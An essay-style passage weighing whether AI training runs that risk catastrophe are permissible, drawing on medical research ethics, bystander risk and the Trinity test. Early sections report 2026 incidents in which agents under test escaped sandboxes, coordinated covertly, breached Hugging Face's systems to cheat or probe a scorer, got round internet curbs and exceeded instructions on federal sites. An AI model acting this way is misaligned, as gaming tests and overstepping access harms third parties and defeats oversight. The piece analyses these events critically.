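# Is it permissible to run AI training whose outcome could be catastrophic and irreversible?

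## What kind of training run is in question, and who bears its risk?

Whether it is permissible to run artificial intelligence (AI) training that could end in catastrophe is a question in applied ethics. It arises because some people who build AI think a future system could kill much or all of humanity, and they continue building. Almost everyone who would die has no say in the decision. "Permissible" here means not morally wrong. A permissible act need not be the best one available, and a legal act can still be wrong.

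### How training works

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or improves an existing one. A model of the kind at issue is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At the start these are more or less random, so the output is gibberish. The training program then takes a piece of text, has the model predict what comes next, measures the error, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across an enormous body of text.

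A later stage, called reinforcement learning, works by trial and error. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or finding a fact. A person or an automatic scorer rates each attempt, and training then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated behaviour more likely. The rating is called the reward. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, reports that improvements increasingly come from the stages after initial training, although more computing power in the initial stage still helps.

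Engineers choose the data, tasks and scoring, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. Bengio and colleagues state that developers cannot fully predict or control it. A model is called misaligned when it pursues goals its developers did not intend. One cause is a score that only approximates what the developers want. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human judges that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more correct. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an agent (an AI system that takes actions on its own to complete a task) to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

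The dispute is about training runs for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It is above all about any run that might produce superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The fault involving the misplaced coin hurts nobody, but people fear that the same sort of fault in such a system would leave them unable to correct it.

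### Harm before release

A frontier model can be dangerous before its public release. During reinforcement learning, it already uses tools to run code, search for information and operate software. The developer also tests the model and uses it internally before releasing it. Developers confine much of this activity to sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the model's actions can affect. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reinforcement learning on frontier models and their internal use as the work the company had considered riskiest, because both can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. OpenAI has also described pausing the internal use of a new model that had worked around an approval system.

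In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing caused this kind of harm to another company. OpenAI had given several models very hard cybersecurity tasks, under reduced safeguards, to measure their capabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of this, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

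OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the episode, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack, which no human directed. OpenAI says a primary driver was the agents' attempts to cheat by looking up solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly meant to find out how the automatic scorer worked. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product. The attack was also pointless, because the scorer did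 not contain the check that the agents were trying to get around.

The connection with training is closer than the word "test" suggests. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model and found that unauthorised communication between agents and attempts at elaborate cheating both became more frequent during the run. Training then reinforced some of the cheating. A team at the company had noticed odd behaviour in late May, but the people who handled the first security problem in early July did not see the significance of that behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. This part of the story comes from OpenAI, and the outside investigation did not cover the earlier training episodes. Wijk and colleagues add that there were so many records that they had to delegate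 much of their reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

A smaller incident on 20 September 2026 happened during a training run. OpenAI, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), described an agent that was practising research tasks on a stored copy of the web, with no permitted access to the live internet. The agent got around the restriction and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's safety case, the structured argument that the system was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Monitoring raised an alert, but the run failed to stop automatically, and staff halted it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The July incident could be blamed on training that had rewarded the wrong thing, but OpenAI said that the reward in the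 September run already penalised such behaviour correctly, which rules out that explanation at least for that run.

Neither incident was a catastrophe. In July the agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its own customers' data. In September an agent got a chatbot to name the capital of France and then sent it 18 more questions. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported further episodes from the summer in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites, apparently without disclosing any non-public information. OpenAI paused part of its training after the July and September incidents and called the July one a "warning shot", which seems a fair description. The incidents are direct evidence that models can break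 out of their confines before release, but only indirect evidence that a later model could do something on a much larger scale.

### Catastrophic, irreversible, third party

A catastrophic outcome is harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting collapse of human control over society, with human extinction as the extreme case. An outcome is irreversible if no later action could undo or compensate for it. After the July incident, OpenAI was still able to respond, and it notified Hugging Face, quarantined the model and strengthened its safeguards. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but after most disasters survivors can rebuild, pay damages and change the rules, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so.

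*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, the outcomes that usually define existential risk. On the "decisive" route, a very powerful system causes one abrupt disaster. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the erosion of institutions, weaken society until a further shock causes irreversible collapse. If the danger is decisive, there may be one training run that someone should not have started. If it is accumulative, each run adds a little to the total risk, and any wrong is more like that of polluting. Most arguments about permissibility concern the decisive route.

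A third party is someone who is exposed to a risk but neither decides on the activity nor takes part in it. Hugging Face was in that position in July. If the outcome is human extinction, nearly everyone alive is a third party, including small children. Executives and researchers would die too, but they chose to take part. Ordinary users are a less clear case, because their fees help pay for the next run, yet nobody asks them whether it should go ahead. Someone who has never used a chatbot stands to lose as much from extinction as the chief executive of an AI company. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that adoption probably remains below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

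### How much anyone knows about the risk

Training runs also differ in how much anyone knows about their danger, and the moral question changes with that knowledge. Some runs are known to be harmless. If a botanist trains a small model to sort photographs of leaves, strangers have no grounds to object that it endangers them.

The risk of disaster from a frontier run isn't known in the way that engineers know how often a certain valve fails. If it were known, and small, say one in a million, the moral question would resemble familiar ones about dams and aircraft. Knowledge of that kind comes from a long record or a well-tested theory, and we can't build up a record of human extinctions because no one would survive the first. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that there are no actuarial statistics to consult,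 as there are for asteroid strikes, and no precisely confirmed model to calculate from, as there is for feared accidents in physics.

The remaining runs are those whose risk nobody can estimate, which for now include frontier training. Bengio and colleagues judge that there is too little evidence to determine reliably whether, and how, the capabilities and tendencies of current systems would develop into a risk of losing control. This does not mean the risk is large. It may be zero for the next run and considerable for a later one, and there is no agreed way to tell the two apart beforehand.

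### What the developers' own staff say

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had researched training methods for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Such resignations are not rare, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this one differed because two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly confirmed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, wrote that he personally puts the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", and that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction,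 and that more senior employees are more concerned.

These people know the work from the inside, and what they say is awkward for a company preparing to sell shares to the public. But Hubinger's figure is one man's judgement, and it covers everything that all developers do over ten years, not the risk of any particular run. If 100 frontier runs took place in the decade, each with the same independent chance *p* of ending in extinction, a total risk of 10 percent would require (1 − *p*)^100 = 0.9, which makes *p* about 0.105 percent, or one in 950. If instead only one of the 100 were dangerous, the first to produce a superintelligence, that run would carry the full 10 percent. Hubinger's figure is consistent with both cases, and a person deciding whether to start a given run would want to know which is true.

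Older survey figures are no more reliable. Nolan cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The answer rose to 10 percent when the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI. This is inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Answers that change like this with the wording are rough impressions, and they show little more than that the worry is common among people who know the field.

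### Doubts about the premise

Jecker and colleagues argue in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI is already doing and from the unfair distribution of its benefits. They also see a conflict of interest when an industry that profits from AI leads the public debate about its ethics. They do not dismiss extinction risk, but want it considered alongside other urgent concerns. The conflict of interest is real, though it is as much a reason to discount a company's reassurances as its warnings.

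In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, object to what they call false precision. They argue that expert polls collect personal opinions, not frequencies like the one behind the odds of a coin toss. Multiplying even a 1 percent opinion by a practically infinite number of future people makes every present concern, including human rights, seem negligible. This is a strong objection to the 10 percent figures, but discarding a badly founded number leaves the risk unknown and doesn't show that it is negligible. Loi and colleagues also reject the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. If they are right, the moral question is more pressing, because starting a run is then a choice for which people can be held responsible.

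Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that their bold claims often lacked support and that they tended to describe machines as if they were people. In their view, the scenarios can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. This is a good reason to distrust much of the academic literature, but a weaker reason to distrust the premise itself, because they excluded everything that had not passed peer review and ran their search in September 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face incident. It is no longer speculation that agents can escape their confines during development. The critics are still right that how such an escape would lead to everyone's death is speculative.

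The objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is different, because it concerns where society should spend its attention. Someone could agree that governments talk too much about extinction and too little about discrimination, and still think it wrong to start a run that might kill everyone. Kasirzadeh's accumulative account further weakens the contrast between present harms and catastrophe, since on that account present harms are part of how an irreversible collapse could happen.

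Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel included nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, take a position between the camps. In February 2026, five months before the July incident, they wrote that existing systems posed no immediate risk of a loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of such a risk in future systems remained uncertain. They thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research. Their assessment is therefore compatible with very different expectations of a training run in 2029.

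The moral question is therefore whether anyone may start a training run if it carries a real chance of a catastrophic and irreversible outcome. Someone who believes that no run now planned carries such a chance can still ask what would follow if one did. Being convinced of the danger does not settle the question, since people put strangers at some risk of death every time they drive to work, and few think that driving is wrong.

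## What does research ethics say about risk to people outside the experiment?

Drivers put strangers at risk every day without asking permission, but medical researchers may not do this to their patients, and they have had written rules about it since 1947. AI companies call much of their own work research, so those rules are an obvious place to look for guidance on training runs. However, the rules deal almost entirely with people inside the experiment.

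### What the codes require

American judges drew up *The Nuremberg Code* in August 1947, while trying Nazi doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first of its ten principles makes the subject's voluntary consent essential. Several others limit the risk even when the subject has consented. The experiment must be likely to produce results that benefit society and that no other method could provide, and it must build on animal experiments and knowledge of the disease. Nobody should conduct it if there is prior reason to believe it will cause death or disabling injury. The risk must never exceed what the humanitarian importance of the problem warrants. Experimenters must prepare for even remote possibilities of injury, and the scientist in charge must be ready to stop at any stage. *Fifty Years Later*, an anniversary article, calls the Code the most important document in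 the history of medical research ethics.

The Belmont Report (1979), written by a US national commission, sets out three principles behind such rules: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons is the basis of informed consent, the agreement of someone who understands the risk and is free to refuse. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising possible benefits and minimising possible harms. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that one should not injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but added that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, which may itself put people at risk. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. The commission recognised that research can affect subjects' families and society at large, but it gave special weight to the subjects.

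The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, last revised in 2024, governs medical research with human participants. Under the declaration, researchers should carefully consider who benefits and who bears the risks and burdens, because research takes place amid structural inequities.

The Common Rule, the legally binding US federal policy on research with people, is published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). It requires an institutional review board, usually a committee at a university or hospital, to approve a study before it starts. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks to subjects, and that those risks are reasonable given the expected benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge. These criteria do not cover risks to other people.

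That omission is strange, given the history. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers left disadvantaged black men's syphilis untreated to observe its course, long after an effective treatment became generally available. The Belmont commission condemned the injustice to the men. Hausman (2007) points out in *Third-Party Risks in Research* that the study also put their sexual partners at risk of infection.

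### Is a training run human-subjects research?

The Common Rule, the US regulation on human-subjects research, almost certainly doesn't cover AI training of this kind. It applies to research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, so a run that a company pays for itself will normally fall outside it. A department head can extend the rule to other research, but only if the department already conducts, supports or regulates that research.

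The definitions of "research" and "human subject" also limit what the rules cover. "Research" means a systematic investigation, including development, testing and evaluation, designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A frontier run fits this only partly, because developers publish findings but mainly want a product. A "human subject" is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information, through intervention or interaction with that person or by using identifiable private information. A user whose private conversations go into the training data might qualify. Someone whose only connection to the run is that it could kill her doesn't qualify, however great the danger to her, because the developer collects no information about her. A privately funded run therefore doesn't need a review board's approval even if its own staff think it might endanger billions, whereas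 a federally funded study that draws blood from 30 volunteers does.

Under the regulation, a board that reviewed the run anyway "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", for example effects on public policy. On its plain wording, this clause excludes only harm that comes from using the findings, not harm done by the experiment itself. Hausman calls the first kind of risk outcome-related and the second process-related. If physicists publish a result and somebody builds a weapon with it, the harm is outcome-related. Process-related harms include a volunteer in a vaccine trial infecting his family and the damage done when an AI agent breaks out of its sandbox during training.

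A trained model blurs the distinction between an experiment and the application of the knowledge it produces, because the model is the experiment's result and can also act. A misaligned model might behave well throughout training and cause harm a year later. That harm seems more like part of an unfinished experiment than a consequence of applying knowledge.

Opponents of frontier training gain little from this reading, however. As Hausman reads the regulation, boards may weigh only the risks that the research process poses to subjects, so they couldn't consider the danger to outsiders even without the clause. But he takes these limits to describe the board's job. Weighing risks against the importance of knowledge is hard enough without asking a board to make science policy as well. He doubts that the drafters believed knowledge always does good, and remarks that humans might be better off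 if scientists had never learned to make nuclear weapons. A developer therefore can't cite the clause as evidence that harm to outsiders is morally unimportant.

### Bystander risk

Research ethicists use the term "bystander risk" for the danger a study poses to people who are not its subjects. The clearest example is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers to study a disease or test a vaccine. The University of Washington's *Clinical trials’ ethical liability* credits such trials with vaccines for smallpox and yellow fever, and mentions a malaria study that paid subjects $2,300 for roughly 40 days of observation. A volunteer who goes home while still contagious could infect a flatmate who, unlike him, was not told about the risks, given a chance to refuse, or paid. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* reports that current US standards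 set no specific limit on the risk to such bystanders and do not require their consent. It also gives Holly Fernandez Lynch's objection that this difference in protection is hard to square with the moral equality of participants and bystanders.

Some studies of HIV remission put people outside the experiment at risk. Participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether the virus returns. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* describes a case in which a participant's sexual partner contracted HIV. Partners usually never learn of the risk, and researchers do not always offer them preventive drugs. They get no direct benefit even if the study succeeds.

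*Protecting Third Parties in Human Subjects Research* (Resnik and Sharp 2006) opens with a study comparing two kits for detecting cockroach allergens in 50 homes. The heads of household enrol, but other people live in those homes and may have asthma. As Hausman summarises Resnik and Sharp's view, the general duty to avoid doing harm obliges review boards to consider third parties, though boards may ignore people whom the research does not affect directly. A participant's flatmate would count, but it is less clear whether a stranger who caught an infection from the flatmate would. The restriction makes sense for allergen kits, because it stops a board from having to consider remote consequences. It works badly for contagion, and worse for a feared loss of control over AI, where nearly all the victims would be harmed indirectly.

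*The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the US federal advisory committee SACHRP, takes a similar position. It recommends that boards identify and try to minimise risks to living individuals who do not meet the definition of a subject, and take responsibility for people who may not know of the danger and cannot protect themselves. Nearly everyone alive would fit that description if a training run could cause extinction. *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects* supports a narrower duty that covers only third-party risks researchers can identify and prevent, which would leave out risks that nobody knows how to estimate.

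In 2005, the medical ethicist Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to the risks that research poses to outsiders. Hausman credits him with documenting how studies in medicine, biology and the social sciences can harm them, and with warning that protecting them may compete with protecting subjects. In the challenge trial, for example, researchers can keep the flatmate safe by confining the volunteer to a ward for 40 days, but this restricts his freedom.

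Hausman agrees that the flatmate needs protection but thinks the review board is the wrong body to provide it. In his example, surgeons at the University of Wisconsin wanted to give a dying patient a monkey's liver to keep him alive until a human one became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into humans. The board confined itself to the patient's interests only after hearing that other parties knew of the wider danger. Hausman grants that somebody had to consider such a catastrophe, however improbable. But he argues that review boards can't make general policy, that plant research and nanotechnology can endanger outsiders without having any human subjects, and that a board with two groups to protect may protect the subjects less well. He adds that bystanders, who have not consented and get no compensation, presumably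 need more stringent protection than subjects do. This last point matters most for AI, because it means that having no human subjects is no reason to hold a training run to a lower standard.

Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues wrote *Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (2018) after serving on an expert panel that considered a challenge trial, in which researchers would deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. Zika can pass to sexual partners and damage a fetus, and in 2017 the panel judged that such a trial would be premature. Shah and colleagues argue that existing oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders and with studies justified only by a benefit to society that varies with circumstances. A challenge trial, for example, may be very valuable during an epidemic but have little value once a vaccine exists. By this reasoning, an AI developer would need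 to explain what a particular training run adds now to what society already has, rather than rely on a general claim that AI will do good.

Eyal (2019), in *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, makes the more modest proposal that, because ethicists have not settled what researchers owe to nonparticipants, they begin with the "low-hanging fruit", the protections that are easiest to justify. These might include counselling or preventive drugs for partners in an HIV study, or a working automatic stop in a training run. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open what to do if a serious danger remains after all the easy protections are in place.

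*Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* reports that some ethicists want researchers to get informed consent from the third parties at risk, or from their community, before a challenge trial begins. This consent is unnecessary if strict isolation of participants and rigorous biosafety bring the risk to outsiders close to zero. Otherwise, health authorities can monitor the surrounding area and genotype any strains they find to see whether the infection has spread. AI developers also rely on isolation and surveillance, in the form of sandboxes and monitoring. Outsiders would have little to object to if the sandboxes were as reliable as a sealed ward, but the escapes of July and September 2026 show that they weren't.

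Still, there is some reason to treat bystanders differently from subjects. Suppose a trial that could save thousands of lives a year needs 100 subjects and only 50 agree. The researchers may not conscript the other 50. But if one neighbour objects to a slight risk of infection from the trial, letting her stop it seems excessive. The researchers would be using the conscripts for their own purposes, whereas the risk to the neighbour is only a side effect. This shows at most that she lacks a veto, and she could still be entitled to a limit on the risk. US research rules usually allow only "minimal" risk to subjects who have not consented, roughly the level of daily life, while tort law allows "reasonable" risks to strangers. It is also unclear whether anyone could obtain consent from all of humanity.

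### The Nuremberg principles and a frontier run

The Nuremberg Code protects "the experimental subject", so it applies to outsiders only by analogy. Hausman argues that people who can't consent need stricter protection, which is a fair reason to try the analogy. Judged by the Code, a frontier training run does worst on the requirement to prepare against accidents and, surprisingly, best on the rule against experiments expected to cause death.

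A training run meant to catch up with a rival has a weak claim to necessity, because the rival's model can already supply most of the results. A run that goes beyond all existing models has a stronger claim, since nobody can study a capability that no model has. The developer would still have to name a specific result for the good of society, not just "a better model", and explain why a smaller or more specialised model couldn't deliver it.

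The judges expected the prior evidence to come from animal experiments. The nearest equivalent in AI is testing smaller and earlier models, which can teach developers a good deal. But animal tests can reveal harm to organs that humans share, such as kidneys, while a weaker model may lack the ability that would make a stronger one dangerous. OpenAI's safety case for the September run wrongly assumed that the model could not get online, and Bengio and colleagues found too little evidence to forecast a loss of control. Even if a developer has done the available tests, the Code requires the earlier results to justify the experiment, and tests that can't detect the feared outcome can't justify it.

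The Code's rule about death forbids an experiment where there is prior reason to believe that death or disabling injury "will occur". Spreading Hubinger's 10 percent evenly over 100 runs gives each run a one-in-950 risk of killing everyone, a figure used here as an illustration and not an estimate. In a drug trial with 10,000 volunteers, each facing an independent one-in-950 chance of death, about ten would die, and the chance of no deaths would be roughly 0.003 percent. The researchers would have reason to believe that deaths will occur, so the Code would forbid the trial. A training run with the same risk would have a 949-in-950 chance of killing nobody, so the Code, read literally, permits it. Yet each person's danger is the same in both cases, and the run's average toll, for a population of 8 billion, is about 8.4 million deaths.

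That can't be what the rule is for. It assumes that subjects are harmed one by one, as they are by drugs and surgery, and it can't sensibly be applied to a harm that affects either all of them or none. A defender of the run may still insist that the wording permits it, but that permission offers little moral support because the judges had no occasion to consider such a case.

The requirement of proportion is easier to interpret, because the Code sets a limit on risk that rises with the "humanitarian importance" of the problem. Researchers may take more risk for a cancer drug than for a baldness treatment, and profit alone doesn't justify any risk. To apply the limit, someone has to estimate both the benefits and the risk. The Belmont commission wanted reviewers to check whether an investigator's estimates were reasonable given known facts or other studies, but there are few relevant facts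 or studies on extinction. If the risk is unknown, no one can show whether it is above or below the limit. The Code makes staying within the limit a condition that the experimenter has to meet before starting, so ignorance of the risk counts against going ahead.

Developers have most clearly fallen short of the requirement to prepare against "even remote possibilities" of injury, disability or death. They do use sandboxes, monitors and automatic stops, but in July the agents got round the barriers meant to isolate them from one another, and in September the automatic stop failed. Engineers can repair these faults, and a better-prepared laboratory could satisfy the principle for ordinary accidents. It is much harder to see what facilities would be adequate against extinction, because nothing exists that could do for a whole species what a resuscitation team does for a hospital patient.

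The scientist in charge has a duty to end the experiment on probable cause to believe that continuing is likely to injure, disable or kill the subject. OpenAI showed that it can stop by pausing some of its training after both incidents, and it deserves more credit for this than its critics tend to give. But stopping works only if someone notices and understands the danger in time, and OpenAI did not understand its early warnings before the July attack. Stopping must also end the danger, and switching off a system would achieve little if it had already copied itself elsewhere. No system has been shown to have done this in either incident, so for now the possibility is a reason to stop early rather than evidence that stopping is impossible.

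### Developers who share the danger

The rule about expected deaths makes an exception, "perhaps", for experiments in which the experimental physicians also serve as subjects. A training run that killed everyone would also kill its developers, so can they claim the exception?

AI developers meet the exception's literal condition because they would be among the victims. Their willingness to take the risk is also some evidence that they think it is small, or at least worth taking, since people rarely risk their children's lives for money. But the exception applies only to the rule about death, and the requirement of consent still holds. A doctor who takes an untested drug herself may perhaps give it to a colleague who volunteers, but she may not add it to the town's water supply, even if she drinks the water too.

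People who share the danger don't necessarily share the rewards. A researcher with stock in the company stands to gain wealth and professional standing, while a farmer who never uses its products faces the same risk of extinction with little to gain. The Belmont commission considered it unjust to draw research subjects unduly from groups unlikely to benefit from the results, and that objection applies readily to a technology with few users across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Developers may also be unusually hopeful about AI or unusually willing to gamble, since people who were neither would be less likely to join. Their willingness to bear the risk themselves suggests that they are sincere, but it isn't enough to show others that the risk is acceptable.

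### Would the codes forbid too much?

A defender of frontier training can object that this stretches the codes far beyond their purpose. Doctors have special duties to identifiable patients who trust them, and no engineer has that relationship with the whole world. If the Nuremberg principles covered everyone a new technology might affect, they would forbid much that people rightly accept. An airline could not get consent from every household under a flight path, nor could a car maker prepare against every remote possibility of injury from a new type of brake. *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996) argues that the judges meant the Code to reach well beyond the Nazi crimes, but even this broader reading concerns research in medical institutions.

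This objection works against the view that the codes apply directly to technology, but it is weaker against an argument based on the reasons for their limits. Aircraft and brakes have long records of failure, investigators who examine each crash, and survivors who can sue. People under the flight path also benefit from air travel, even if only by receiving mail. Where risks are small, familiar and open to compensation, there is good reason to relax the requirements used in medicine. A possible extinction has none of those features. But the argument then rests on the size and irreversibility of the harm, and research ethics provides a good list of things to check but no threshold for how much of either is too much.

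### Review boards for AI

In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that research aimed at general AI is unethical, and he compares it with human cloning. He warns that a system able to solve any kind of problem and improve itself could make humans superfluous and lead to their extinction. It might also be conscious, in which case experiments could make it suffer. He accepts research on narrow AI, such as systems that sort mail or check spelling, and proposes review boards for AI research modeled on those in medicine.

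His argument depends on how likely those outcomes are, and he uses it to condemn a whole field, whereas a board would examine one proposal at a time. Narrow and general AI have also proved hard to tell apart in advance, since today's general-purpose models begin their training by predicting text. The boards he proposes are more useful, because someone who rejects his verdict on general AI could still want an outside body to review a frontier training run before it starts.

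Critics also complain that companies experiment on the public without ethical checks. When a company releases a model to millions of people and corrects it when things go wrong, it learns from them much as a researcher learns from subjects, but the Common Rule will usually not require a board to approve the release. The Belmont commission held that any activity with an element of research should undergo review, but it declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left that to a successor. For frontier models, though, a review at release would come too late to prevent harm like that of July.

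Medical review boards have a veto worth copying. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may not approve research that its board has refused, though they may turn down research that the board has approved. If an AI company's review board had the same veto, it could stop a training run over the chief executive's objections. But the company would still have chosen the board's members, and they would be judging one of its most expensive projects. Hausman considers medical boards too parochial to decide for outsiders even in a university hospital, where the commercial pressure is milder.

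Under one proposal, public funders such as the US National Institutes of Health would require every applicant, for a trial period of a few years, to estimate the risks to nonparticipants on a standard form and justify any they foresee. This would cover research with no human subjects. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP 2021) acknowledged in its programme for a workshop on third-party risk that such research can endanger outsiders and is typically not reviewed by the boards. However, a grant requirement would not bind a company that pays for its own computers, so for frontier AI a government would have to require the form by law.

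Hausman would go further and have representative institutions set the rules, because people endangered by research should have some say in it. He concedes that this is harder when research crosses borders, since legitimate authorities may disagree about what to permit. If a training run might kill people in every country, a board answering to one government would give most of them no say.

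## How were earlier experiments with a feared global outcome decided?

Scientists have gone ahead with several experiments that some people feared could cause global harm, though nobody has ever set up a board that could speak for everyone a dangerous experiment might kill. The best documented are the first atomic bomb test and the experiments at two particle colliders. More recently, biologists have faced the same problem with engineered influenza viruses and mirror-image bacteria. The relevant facts in each case are who estimated the risk, who made the decision, whether they consulted anyone else, and what would have stopped them.

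### Trinity

People who worry about AI often mention Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, held in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. In the popular version, the physicists thought the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and went ahead without knowing whether it would. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, gave roughly this version in a 2026 comment on a petition about the pace of AI development. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that the physicists had settled the question before the test. The post is closer to the truth than Zhao's comment, but it makes the question sound more settled than it was.

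The fear dates from the summer of 1942, when Edward Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat more air and cause more fusion. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Compton later recalled that the two men thought further experiments were necessary to rule the danger out. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that they also decided to continue because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, did his own calculation. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

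Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, dated August 1946, thirteen months after the test. Burning can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The reaction that worried them most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 million electronvolts. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so the energy escapes.

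Where the three men were unsure of a number, they chose one that made disaster more likely. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei would fuse whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every fusion would release the full 17.7 million electronvolts. Even with these assumptions, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The losses were thousands of times the gains at lower temperatures, but only 1.6 times the gains at the highest. To reach that ratio, a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to billions of degrees, because alpha particles would carry the energy out of anything smaller. According to the LessWrong post, the Trinity bomb fell short of this by a factor of about 100 million.

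LA-602 nevertheless ends by mentioning a "distant possibility" that some less simple kind of burning could keep itself going. It calls further work "highly desirable" because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report came after the test, so the mathematician Olle Häggström is wrong to take this, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), as evidence that the project tested the bomb despite an inconclusive report. But he is right that there was a gap in knowledge. Wiescher and Langanke point out that in 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so physicists could not call ignition strictly impossible. Oak Ridge National Laboratory did not build an accelerator to measure this until the early 1950s, and the measured rate was lower than the report had assumed.

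Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive for the comparison. Bethe had no such doubts, and he used stars to check the theory. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, he argued that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars, where even the reaction between protons and carbon takes millions of years to use up the carbon.

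The most famous figure, Compton's limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world, is also the least reliable. It comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who reported in 1959 that Compton had set this limit and that the calculated chance had come out slightly lower. She also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure, because LA-602 contains nothing from which to derive a probability. Bethe gave two conflicting explanations. He once wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the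 top of his head". Kent infers that Compton probably did say what Buck reported, because he never corrected her account even though it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's lives.

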